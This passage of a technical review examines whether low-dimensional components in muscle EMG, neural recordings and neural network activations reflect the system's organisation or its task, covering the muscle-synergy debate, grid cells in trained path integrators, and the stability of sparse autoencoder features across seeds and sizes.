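- If the limb produces every force it can, in all directions and at all strengths, researchers don't need a model. The feasible activations then fill the whole space of muscle activity, so any reduction must come from the nervous system.

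The last design could take too long and tire the participants, and the electrodes would have to stay in place throughout. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas therefore recommended using forces of a fixed strength together with a model of the limb. They knew of no study that had adequately controlled for these constraints.

Even the last design would not show that the nervous system groups muscles. Suppose that a controller sets every muscle separately but always chooses the activations with the smallest sum of squares. If $f$ is the force and the columns of $H$ are the forces that the muscles produce, then, leaving aside the limits on activation, the controller's choice is

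$$m = H^{\mathsf T}(HH^{\mathsf T})^{-1}f.$$

A force has three components, so this rule confines the activity of any number of muscles to three dimensions. The nervous system would cause this reduction, as the flowchart requires, but by saving effort rather than by activating muscles in fixed groups.

Constraints can also hide synergies that do exist. Steele, Tresch and Perreault tested this in *Consequences of biomechanically constrained tasks in the design and interpretation* (2015). They simulated muscle activity from known synergies and tried to recover those synergies with five common algorithms. When the strengths of the synergies varied at random, some algorithms reached a similarity above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. When a model of the limb had to perform a constrained task, similarity fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

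The synergies were hard to recover mainly because the task made their strengths rise and fall together, which makes separate synergies look like one. More natural variation in the strengths improved recovery of the synergies but did not fully solve the problem. Researchers can add variation by choosing less constrained tasks. In *The role of muscle synergies and task constraints*, which compared stroke survivors with healthy people, such tasks produced a wider range of synergies.

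### Walking with the least effort

De Groote, Jonkers and Duysens (2014), in *Task constraints and minimization of muscle effort result in a small number*, tested whether effort minimisation would produce the synergies that researchers find in human walking. They recorded the movements of nine people and the forces between their feet and the ground, and calculated the torque at each joint. A model with 43 muscles per leg then had to produce those torques. At each moment, the optimiser chose the activations $a_m$ that minimised

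$$\sum_{m=1}^{43} a_m^2,$$

with every activation between 0 and 1. It could set each muscle separately.

NMF found an average of 3.7 synergies per person in the calculated activity. Four people needed three synergies, four needed four, and one needed five. On average, four synergies explained 94 per cent of the variance. One contained mainly buttock and front thigh muscles and was active just after the foot landed, and another contained mainly calf muscles and was active just before the foot pushed off.

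De Groote and colleagues compared these synergies with those from a 2010 study by David Clark and colleagues. Clark's group had recorded EMG from eight leg muscles in 20 healthy people and found a similar number of synergies. When De Groote and colleagues restricted their analysis to the same eight muscles, the muscle weights of the four synergies correlated with Clark's at 0.70, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.92. With only eight weights per synergy, the correlation of 0.70 narrowly missed statistical significance.

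This result fills a gap in Kutch and Valero-Cuevas's argument. The set of feasible forces in their leg model had about seven dimensions, more than researchers usually find in walking. Adding a preference for low effort could explain the difference without any neural grouping of muscles. However, pressing with a foot and walking are different tasks and may differ in their number of dimensions.

The model predicted the activity of the rectus femoris, a thigh muscle, poorly and missed a burst of activity in the hamstrings just before the foot landed. De Groote and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the model's lack of reflexes. The more basic limitation is that the optimiser was given movements recorded from people. If people's synergies influence how they walk, those movements could carry traces of the synergies into the calculation. De Groote and colleagues also acknowledge that the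 nervous system might use synergies that evolved or developed to approximate the least-effort solution. They conclude that EMG synergies are not evidence for synergy control, without claiming that synergy control is false.

De Rugy and colleagues found a similar match at the wrist. NMF fitted the least-effort activity calculated for each participant's muscles about as well as it fitted the recorded activity, and the aiming errors were similar. They also simulated 13 muscles pulling in different directions and varied the task. Four synergies explained at least 90 per cent of the variance in the least-effort activity for targets in a plane, but nine were needed for targets in three dimensions. The muscles were the same in both simulations, so a small number of synergies may reflect the range of tasks more than the controller.

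### Correcting only the errors that matter

Effort minimisation is part of a broader theory that the nervous system continually calculates, or has learned, the best response to the body's current state. *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) showed that the best controller for typical movements corrects only errors that interfere with the goal, because correcting harmless errors would take effort and add noise.

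Suppose two muscles push in the same direction and their forces must add up to 10 newtons. If noise changes the forces from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4, the total is still right and the controller does nothing. If noise changes them to 6 and 5, the total is 1 newton too high, and the correction that takes the least effort reduces each force by half a newton, to 5.5 and 4.5. The controller always corrects the two muscles together, so in the recordings they look like a synergy with equal weights. But this pattern depends on the goal, and a synergy wired into the spinal cord should not change so easily. If the muscles pulled against each other and only the difference between their forces mattered, the controller would correct them in opposite directions.

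This theory predicts more variation in the combinations of muscle activity that don't affect the task than in those that do. *Structured Variability of Muscle Activations Supports the Minimal Intervention Principle* (Valero-Cuevas, Venkadesan and Todorov, 2009) tested the prediction on the index finger, where every muscle could be recorded. Eight volunteers with wire electrodes in all seven muscles of the finger pressed down with the fingertip to follow a target force on a screen. A linear model based on muscle activity explained a median of 91 per cent of the variance in the downward force.

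The force at the fingertip has three components, so three dimensions of muscle activity change it and four don't. While the volunteers held a steady force for ten seconds, the variance per dimension was 0.73 times as large in the three dimensions that change the force as in the four that don't. Active muscles are noisier than relaxed ones, but this did not explain the difference. Fatigue or a change of strategy between attempts could not explain it either, because the analysis used only fluctuations within each attempt.

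The same recordings were also hard to explain with synergies. The first principal component explained about 50 per cent of the variance, the second 14 per cent, and the other five between 4 and 8 per cent each. If the nervous system could control the finger only through two or three synergies, the remaining components should have contained little but measurement noise. Some of their variance probably was electrode noise, but noise independent in each muscle could not explain why correlations between muscles helped keep the force steady.

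Valero-Cuevas and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their results with earlier studies, most of which compared movements toward different targets. The nervous system might use synergies to plan a movement and then correct individual muscles while carrying it out. They add that if synergies are low-level mechanisms that serve most tasks, evidence of them should appear in every task, including this one.

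The lower variability in the dimensions that matter is not conclusive evidence of feedback control either. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* reproduced the same kind of asymmetry in a simulated pointing task without any sensory feedback. The simulated arm tensed opposing muscles in advance, which made it stiff enough to resist errors in the direction that mattered. The principle may also apply better to muscles than to the brain. *Constraints on neural redundancy* tested whether the principle could predict neural activity that has no effect on the output, and found its predictions inaccurate.

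### Saving muscle effort or synergy effort

If people minimise effort muscle by muscle, a model that does the same should predict their muscle activity. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* (Borzelli, Berger and colleagues, 2013) compared such a model with one that minimises the effort of activating synergies. The data analysed came from eight people who pushed with one hand in 32 directions, at a fifth of their maximum force, while electrodes recorded 17 arm and shoulder muscles. NMF yielded six or seven synergies per person.

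The researchers estimated the force that each muscle produces at the hand, which gave them the matrix $H$. One model then chose the muscle activations $m$ that solved

$$\min \lVert m\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f=Hm,$$

and the other chose the synergy strengths $c$ that solved

$$\min \lVert c\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f=HWc.$$

The muscle model had an average $R^2$ of 0.02, so it was hardly better than predicting the same average activity for every direction. The synergy model reached 0.65. When NMF fitted the strengths directly to the recordings, the same synergies reached 0.95. Borzelli and colleagues concluded that people activate synergies, but not in the way that requires the least effort.

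De Groote and colleagues object that the comparison favoured the synergy model. Its synergies came from the same recordings it then had to predict, whereas the muscle model received no information about which muscles people tend to use together. Borzelli and colleagues showed that synergies from shuffled recordings made much worse predictions. This means that not just any six or seven patterns would have worked, but it doesn't answer the objection, because shuffling removes the information about which muscles are used together. A fairer comparison could extract the synergies from some directions and predict muscle activity in others, or use synergies from a different person.

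People tensed opposing muscles much more than the muscle model's least-effort solution required, so minimising the sum of squared activations cannot fully explain how they pushed. They may have been minimising something else. Borzelli and colleagues suggest that the participants stiffened their arms to hold the cursor steady, as they would when using a tool. *Suboptimal Muscle Synergy Activation Patterns Generalize their Motor Function across Postures* argues that effort alone is unlikely to have shaped synergies, and that they may balance several goals, such as being easy to learn and useful in many situations. A controller of individual muscles could balance the same goals, so this argument doesn't help settle whether the nervous system groups muscles.

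### Infants, stroke patients and left arms

In a reply to Kutch and Valero-Cuevas, Bizzi and Cheung accept that limbs and tasks can couple muscles but argue that the nervous system does so as well. They note that the leg model's feasible forces had about seven dimensions, whereas researchers find only four or five synergies in walking and running, and that the extra reduction could come from neural synergies. They concede that nobody knows whether the two tasks have comparable dimensions. De Groote and colleagues later showed in simulation that low effort could produce the reduction instead.

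They argue against the stretch explanation by citing frogs whose synergies persisted after surgeons cut the sensory nerves from the leg. Without those nerves, the leg's muscles can't respond to stretching through reflexes. The result does not affect the explanations based on feasible forces or low effort, because neither depends on reflexes.

Bizzi and Cheung's argument from development starts with studies by Francesco Lacquaniti and colleagues, who found that newborns have a few basic patterns of leg muscle activity. Toddlers add new patterns, and the timing of all the patterns keeps changing for years. Bizzi and Cheung suggest that feedback from muscles and tendons gradually adapts spinal circuits to the child's own limbs. The mature synergies would then be neural and match the mechanics of the body. If so, a synergy's fit with the limb's mechanics would not be evidence against a neural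 origin.

This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because both explanations now predict synergies that fit the limb. The developmental findings don't distinguish between the two explanations either. As children grow, their limbs change shape and they take up new tasks, such as standing and walking without support. A controller that set each muscle separately would also produce new patterns as it learned these tasks.

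Stroke offers a better comparison because it damages the brain and usually affects one arm more than the other, but leaves their mechanics similar. In people with mild or moderate impairment, Cheung, Bizzi and colleagues found similar synergies in both arms, although the affected arm moved much less well. They took this as a sign that the synergies are stored in the brainstem or spinal cord and that the damaged cortex activates them incorrectly. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas respond that two arms with the same mechanics would have similar synergies anyway.

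Mechanics is a weaker explanation for the differences a later study found between stroke patients' two arms. In some patients, several synergies from the unaffected arm had merged into one in the affected arm, and merging was greater in patients with more severe impairment. In others, a synergy had split into parts, and splitting was related to time since the stroke. Bizzi and Cheung argue that these links with the state of the nervous system make a neural contribution likely. The evidence supports that claim, but a controller of individual muscles would also coordinate them differently after brain damage. Patients may also perform the tasks differently with the affected arm, which would change the constraints on its muscles.

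*Muscle activities in similar arms performing identical tasks reveal the neural basis* (2020) compared the two arms of 41 healthy, right-handed adults, who performed a variety of tasks with each arm. The activation of some synergies differed between the arms, most of all when participants had to control a force without moving. The study attributes the differences to neural control, since the arms have essentially the same mechanical structure.

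That inference is reasonable if the two arms are similar enough in strength and the participants performed the tasks identically. But the arms differed in how strongly people activated the synergies, and that difference does not show that the nervous system stores the muscle groups. A controller that sets each muscle separately could also use the right arm differently from the left, especially after a lifetime of practice with one hand.

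## How data, environments and training targets produce features

Limbs and tasks allow few workable patterns of muscle activity, so EMG recordings can look as if a handful of muscle synergies produced them. A network's internal activity depends on the observations the network receives and on the behaviour that training rewards, even though no limb restricts it. Both can produce components that would appear under almost any internal organisation.

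### Fifty units and two variables

Suppose an agent's task state consists of two numbers, its coordinates on a flat floor, and 50 units respond to them linearly. If $s$ is the position and the 50-by-2 matrix $A$ contains the weights, then

$$h = As, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(h) = A\,\mathrm{Cov}(s)\,A^{\mathsf T}.$$

The rank of a product is never higher than the rank of any of its factors. $A$ has only two columns, so the covariance of the 50 units has a rank of at most two, and two principal components explain all of the variance. This is true for any choice of the 100 weights, whether half of the units follow one coordinate and half the other, or every unit mixes the two at random. Because the task limits the number of components, changing the weights can change their directions but can't produce more than two.

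Nonlinear units can exceed this limit. Suppose the state is the agent's heading $\theta$, written as $s = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, all headings are equally common, and the 50 units have preferred headings $\varphi_i$ spaced evenly around the circle. If unit $i$ has the activity $\cos(\theta - \varphi_i)$, two components again explain everything. With ReLU, the activity becomes

$$h_i = \max(0,\ \cos(\theta - \varphi_i)).$$

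The first two components then explain 84 per cent of the variance and the next two 15 per cent. If each unit responded only to headings within a few degrees of its own, PCA would need almost 50 components. The number of components in a nonlinear network therefore depends on both the task and how narrowly the units are tuned.

An SAE can split the same variable into as many features as it has latents. The activations of the linear units form a circle. An SAE with eight latents that can use only one at a time reconstructs these activations best by spacing the latents evenly, so that each covers a 45-degree arc. The latents then capture 95 per cent of the activations' squared length and have clear labels such as "heading north-east". An SAE with 16 latents would find 16 headings. The network does represent its heading, but the division into eight or 16 parts comes from the SAE.

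### How much room a task leaves

Neuroscientists often find that a few components capture most of the variance in recordings of dozens or hundreds of neurons. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) reports this pattern in 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys, and derives an upper limit on the number of dimensions such recordings can have.

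Their argument starts with one movement of duration $T$, averaged over many repetitions. The joint activity of the neurons traces a path, which can enter a new dimension only by bending, and it takes time to bend. If $\tau$ is roughly the time that the activity needs to change appreciably, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{T}{\tau}.$$

A monkey's reach might last 600 milliseconds. If $\tau$ were 100 milliseconds, the limit would be 4.8, however many neurons the researchers recorded.

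When the monkey reaches in several directions, the angle of the reach becomes a second task parameter, and the path becomes a surface. The surface has two coordinates but can curve through many more dimensions, as the activity of the rectified heading units does. Gao and colleagues call the general limit on the number of dimensions neural task complexity. It is the size of the range of task parameters, measured in units of the distance over which activity changes appreciably.

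Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, report that recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions supported this explanation of low dimensionality. If the explanation is right, recording more neurons during the same task will not reveal more dimensions. *How the brain might work* (2017) further concludes that the low-dimensional signals seen in brains may be an artifact of overly simple tasks.

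The limit depends on the circuit as well as the task, because researchers have to measure $\tau$ from the neurons. A circuit whose activity changes slowly has a lower limit. Still, if the number of dimensions is close to the limit, the task and the smoothness of the activity are enough to explain it. A number far below the limit would be better evidence that the circuit's organisation restricts its activity.

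### Features that always occur together

Suppose that in every recorded scene, a key lies beside a door. If both features have strength $f$ and their directions are $v_1$ and $v_2$, then for any vector $d$,

$$f v_1 + f v_2 = f(v_1 + d) + f(v_2 - d).$$

Every choice of $d$ gives the same reconstruction, so a reconstruction objective can't identify the original directions. A sparsity penalty doesn't help either. As in feature absorption, one latent along the sum of two perpendicular directions incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents, so the SAE learns one "key and door" latent.

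Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word becomes inefficient only once trees and sidewalks occur separately, because describing a tree alone then takes a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first. Their proof that SAEs recover the most common features therefore assumes that, for every pair of features, each sometimes occurs without the other. A separate result covers cases where one feature implies another, as a species implies its genus.

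Where the features occur together also matters. If keys and doors were separate during the agent's training and coincided only in the recordings, the network may represent them separately, and a wider set of recordings can reveal this. If they always coincided during training, the agent did not need to distinguish them. The merged latent may then accurately describe the network, and the mistake would be to label it "door".

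### Properties that any good agent would reveal

A probe can also find a property already obvious in the agent's observation. If a driving agent's camera image includes the speedometer, a probe on a later layer may predict the speed accurately even though the network has done little more than pass the reading along. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this as a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, because the researcher measures whether a simple readout can recover the speed but claims that the network computes it.

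Success at the task creates a similar problem at the output end of the network. Suppose the agent should brake exactly when an obstacle is less than ten metres away, and it chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time. Its choices alone then predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether an obstacle is that close. The last layer determines those choices, so a suitable probe of that layer must do at least as well. A probe accuracy of 95 per cent there adds nothing to what we know from the agent's behaviour. Decoding the exact distance to the obstacle would be more informative, because the choice to brake doesn't reveal it.

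Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, make a related point with a system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs. Any such system will have some representation of round red objects, so finding one in both a network and a brain is not surprising. But a system can spread this information over its units in many ways, so the task alone gives little reason to expect individual units in the network to resemble individual neurons in the brain. In their main example, such a resemblance did seem to appear.

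### The grid-cell dispute

In 2005, neuroscientists reported that some neurons in a rat's entorhinal cortex become active when the rat is at regularly spaced places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. They called these neurons grid cells. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. The nearby hippocampus contains place cells, most of which are active when the rat is at one or a few places.

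Many neuroscientists think that grid cells serve path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. In 2018, two groups trained networks to do this and found units with grid-like activity. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found mainly square lattices, and Andrea Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal ones. If training on path integration were enough to produce grid cells, that would suggest why brains have them.

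Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, doubted the second of these results because the units in Banino's network had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise. The grid score measures how closely a unit's activity map matches itself after a 60-degree rotation. They trained three architectures to produce the activity of simulated place cells. With broad place cells, all three learned square lattices. When each place cell also had a surround, a ring in which its activity fell below its resting level, the lattices became irregular. When they kept the surround and also prevented negative activity, all three learned regular hexagonal lattices.

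### What the training target contributed

Sorscher and colleagues explain these results by treating a unit's activity across the floor as a sum of waves. The network learns the waves that are strongest in its target. For a simple bump of width $\sigma$, the strength falls steadily as the waves get shorter, so no particular wavelength stands out. Subtracting a wider bump changes this. If both bumps have the same total weight and the second is twice as wide, the strength of waves with frequency $k$ is proportional to

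$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}.$$

This is zero at $k=0$ and peaks at about $k = 0.96/\sigma$, a wavelength of about $6.5\sigma$. A target 12 centimetres wide therefore favours waves that repeat about every 78 centimetres. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice, and the ban on negative activity favours this combination. The programmer's choice of $\sigma$ determines the lattice spacing.

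Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how much grid cells depend on the training target by training more than 11,000 networks in a simulated room 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser and other settings, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before. Given a starting position and a series of velocities, the networks had to output their position as coordinates, as simple bumps, or as one of two kinds of bump with a surround. The two kinds were a difference of Gaussians and a difference of softmaxes, which gives the two bumps equal total weight before subtracting one from the other.

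Most networks learned to track their position to within ten centimetres, but few had even one unit with a grid score above 0.8. Lattices appeared when the training target was a difference of softmaxes, but not when it was coordinates or simple bumps. Of 1,086 runs with differences of Gaussians, only one matched the difference of softmaxes, and two repetitions of that run with different random starting values did not.

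Other results also suggested that the grid cells came from the training target. The lattice spacing grew with the width of the simulated place cells' bumps, and each network learned only one spacing, whereas the modules in a brain have several. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells different widths and several bumps each, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position just as well but did not develop grid cells.

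The share of networks with grid cells depends on which settings researchers include, so it doesn't measure how often path integration produces grid cells in general. But thousands of networks learned path integration without developing grid cells, which refutes the claim that path integration alone produces them.

### The reply and later work

In a published reply, Sorscher and colleagues presented the criticism as a complaint about fine-tuning, reported that grid cells were robust to changes in the target's width, and offered new code in which simple bumps produced square lattices. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes and answers this reply.

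Schaeffer and colleagues respond that the reply tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while their own tests ranged from 8 to 20. When they repeated these tests with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, to match the reply, the grid cells were still sensitive to width. They also found that the new code used a different architecture and applied dropout, which switched off half of the relevant units at random during training. With little or no dropout, the square lattices disappeared, although the networks still tracked their position well.

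The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. A short summary on the first page of the 2023 theory paper calls "center-surround outputs" essential, although the paper's highlights list only path integration and nonnegative activity. One of the three architectures, a feedforward network, doesn't perform path integration, so path integration can't explain its hexagonal patterns. The two sides still disagree, mainly about whether the targets are plausible and how reliably those targets produce grid cells.

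Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the debate and find the sensitivity to settings "clearly not fatal", because a brain could have the right settings. They consider the surround a more serious problem, since simple bumps fit real place cells better. But they also find that adding path integration aligns the hexagons, as in a real module. Without it, the hexagons have two orientations, 30 degrees apart. Alignment makes position easy to update, because a given step always moves activity from one cell to the same neighbour, wherever the animal is.

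They conclude that networks develop grid cells when they have to track position, encode it accurately and keep their activity low and nonnegative, although the exact requirements remain unclear. This is compatible with the 2022 criticism. Some of the critics later built a network that learned several modules without simulated place cells as targets, by adding other training objectives.

A network that has grid cells may not use them to track its position. Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies in which networks could path-integrate without their grid units, even though these were the units that most resembled neurons in the brain. The networks instead tracked position with other units, whose activity forms parallel bands across the floor. Each group of these units tracked movement along one direction, and the network then produced hexagons from the bands because its training target rewarded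 hexagonal patterns.

A good statistical match with the brain is also inconclusive. In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues found that networks of this kind predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suspect that these networks did well because their activity had more dimensions, which gives a regression more patterns to combine. Networks with more dimensions tended to predict the recordings better across architectures. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that this correlation is not strong evidence, though two other groups found similar relationships for vision and hearing.

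*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) does not use place cells as training targets. Its recurrent network receives distorted sensory observations and movement signals and learns to predict the next observation. Both grid cells and place cells emerge. This answers the objection that the programmer put the lattice into the target, but other design choices could still matter, such as restricting each unit to only exciting or only inhibiting other units. A large sweep like that of 2022 could show which choices are necessary.

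### Ways to separate the network from its task

The most direct remedy is to widen the task. If the floor limits the 50 linear units to two components, having them also track speed and battery level should raise the number to four. The number of synergies in de Rugy and colleagues' simulation also rose when the targets no longer lay in a plane. If an agent performs a much wider range of tasks well and its activity still has only a few components, the network's organisation becomes a more likely explanation.

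The equivalent of widening the task for an SAE is changing its training data. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections of text and found that any two shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. Most PCA components had no match, and the shared proportion never exceeded 15 per cent. The shared SAE features are less likely to be by-products of one collection, although they could still reflect co-occurrences common to all five.

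Researchers can also decorrelate variables at test time. In the example of the key and the door, they would keep the latent or probe fixed and record the agent in equal numbers of four kinds of room: with both objects, with only a key, with only a door and with neither. A latent that responds to a key with or without a door tracks keys, and one that responds only when both are present tracks the combination. The unusual rooms may make the agent behave unusually, so researchers need to check that it still performs the task.

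Researchers can test whether a property was already easy to read from the observation by training the same kind of probe on the observation alone. If that probe predicts the property with 94 per cent accuracy and the probe on a later layer reaches 96, the network has made the property only slightly easier to read. For an agent with memory, the comparison probe also needs the past observations. The two probes should be equally simple because, apart from random noise, the activations are a function of the observations, so a sufficiently powerful predictor could always do as well from the observations alone.

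For a similar purpose, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing a network with altered versions of itself, such as copies saved partway through training or copies with only some blocks randomised. Such comparisons can help determine, for example, whether the information was already present in the embeddings.

Finally, researchers can train different architectures on the same task. If a feature appears in only one architecture, that architecture probably contributes to it. If the feature appears in all of them, the task or the training target is a likely cause. This is especially so when one of the networks lacks the ability that the feature is supposed to serve, as the feedforward network did in the grid-cell studies. The feature may still be real in that case, because every network may have learned it and come to rely on it.

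## Whether the same components return

Repeating an analysis is another way to test where its components come from. If the components change when only the algorithm's random starting values change, the difference comes from the algorithm and not from the network, the data or the task. Changing the dataset, the posture or the person is a harder test, and a component that returns after such a change is less likely to be an accident of one recording.

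### Counting matches

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers usually compare two latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. They could pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but then several latents can end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching prevents this. Suppose latents A1 and A2 have these similarities with B1 and B2:

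| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Matching the closest pair first joins A1 to B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total, joining A1 to B2 and A2 to B1 for 1.65.

A pair usually counts as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7. How strict this threshold is depends on how similar unrelated components are by chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.15 with a given latent, so 0.7 is far above chance. Muscle synergies have few entries and none below zero, so unrelated synergies are much more similar by chance. If the weights of 16 muscles are random numbers between 0 and 1, two unrelated synergies have an average similarity of about 0.75, and the closest of five random synergies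 to a given one typically has a similarity of about 0.84. Real synergies often concentrate on a few muscles, which lowers these figures, so researchers need to estimate the chance level from their own data.

Random directions are also too easy a baseline for SAEs. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so even unrelated latents can resemble each other, and SAEs trained on a network with random weights may find the same latents for common words every time. Training SAEs with different seeds on a randomised copy of the network would show how many matches arise when the network has learned nothing.

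### The same data with different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In one layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42 per cent of them. In the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30 per cent.

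The share also depended on the method. It fell when the SAEs had more latents or more active latents per input, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90 per cent agreement in the language model GPT-2. Starting values can also make results misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, began from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching latents between layers probably depended on this.

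A low share doesn't have to mean that the latents are wrong. If Pythia's layer had 78,000 features and each SAE found 32,768 of them at random, two SAEs would share 42 per cent even though every latent was correct. Paulo and Belrose's results with nine seeds count against this simple explanation, however. If each latent had a 42 per cent chance of a match in every other SAE, independently, the share with no match in any of the other eight would be

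$$(1-0.42)^8 \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1 per cent. They found about 35 per cent. Some latents evidently return reliably, while others hardly ever do. The latents with partners in all the other SAEs tended to be active often, and those without any partner tended to be rare, although some unmatched latents were active very often. A long tail of rare but real features would produce much of this pattern, and so would latents that fit noise.

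A good description is not enough to tell whether a latent is real structure or an artifact of the analysis. Latents that returned in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but some that did not return also had good ones. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10.

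The SAEs may also capture the same region of activation space but divide it differently. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues that supports this explanation. In that study, latents that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds. Similarly, different pairs of synergies could fit the three muscles perfectly.

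Two SAEs can also have matching latents even when the boundaries between latents are arbitrary. An SAE that divides an agent's heading into eight equal arcs can start the first arc anywhere. If two such SAEs differ by half an arc, or 22.5 degrees, every latent in one still has a partner in the other with a similarity of 0.92, so all eight count as matches.

### Feature splitting

Changing the size of an SAE alters its latents in a more regular way. In feature splitting, a latent in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that larger SAEs also learn entirely new features. If latents kept splitting as SAEs grew, no size would be the right one, and the level of detail would depend on how many latents the researcher had the compute to train.

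Peng and colleagues explain splitting with the features "pet", "dog" and "cat". Let their directions $p$, $d$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let texts about dogs have the activation $p+d$ and texts about cats $p+c$. An SAE with one latent for these texts points it along $2p+d+c$, and the latent is active for both animals. An SAE with two latents can point them along $p+d$ and $p+c$. Each is then active for only one animal, and neither is active for pets in general. An SAE with three latents can have a separate latent for each feature.

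Whether the SAE uses the third latent this way depends on the strengths of "pet" and "dog". If the two strengths are always equal, two latents already fit perfectly. If one text has $2p+d$ and another has $p+2d$, a latent along $p+d$ reconstructs both as $1.5(p+d)$, with a squared error of 0.5 for each. Separate latents leave no error, but two of them have to be active at once, so the SAE also needs a high enough limit on active latents.

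### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that general latents lost in this way will return in larger SAEs. Like their uniqueness theorem, it assumes that activations are exact sparse sums of feature directions. It also assumes that no small combination of these directions nearly cancels out. According to the theorem, a well-behaved exact dictionary must be the true one, apart from the order of its entries, if it has as many entries as the network has features and the same limit on how many are active at once.

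Real SAEs probably have too few latents for this theorem and never fit exactly. The recovery principle covers these cases. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, and number the network's $M$ features from the most frequent to the least. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ approximately if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features for which the SAE has no room. A larger SAE makes this sum smaller, so it should keep the frequent features and add rarer ones. Besides needing features that sometimes occur separately, the proof assumes that the SAE has the right limit on active latents and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The version for hierarchies guarantees latents that are active at the right times for parents and children, but not that their directions are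 exact.

The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the SAE's size, so making the SAE 32 times as large raises that number less than sixfold. In simulations, Peng and colleagues' SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so the theory predicts that some latents will persist but not how many.

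### Size, data and lost parents

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, so that software can compare texts by meaning. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. Of the latents in the SAEs with 4,096, about 70 per cent had a match in every one of the five larger sizes. These are the shares for Gemini at three sizes, along with a comparison between two seeds:

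| Latents in the SAE | Matched in an SAE with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

Peng and colleagues' results are closer to Paulo and Belrose's when they compare SAEs trained from different seeds. At 32,768 latents, they found 54.5 per cent agreement, compared with 42 per cent for Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoders to agree. Both studies found less agreement between larger SAEs. They differ mostly in their conclusions. Paulo and Belrose take the unmatched latents as evidence against a universal set of features, while Peng and colleagues take the matched ones as the most frequent members of such a set.

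How often latents activate fits the second reading fairly well. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen latent that persisted activated more often than a randomly chosen one that did not in 80 to 92 per cent of comparisons. But latents that respond to common words or topics would also activate often and be easy to find again, whether or not the network uses them.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will learn the same features when those features are common in both datasets, and the overlap between SAEs trained on the five text collections supports this. PCA components matched much less often, but PCA is not a chance baseline. When two components explain almost equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate both of them, so PCA components may fail to match even when the data have stable structure. Peng and colleagues also compared the largest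 SAEs for the two models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents had activity that correlated at 0.7 or more with that of a latent in the other model. A quirk of one network can't explain these matches, but they could result from using the same texts for both models.

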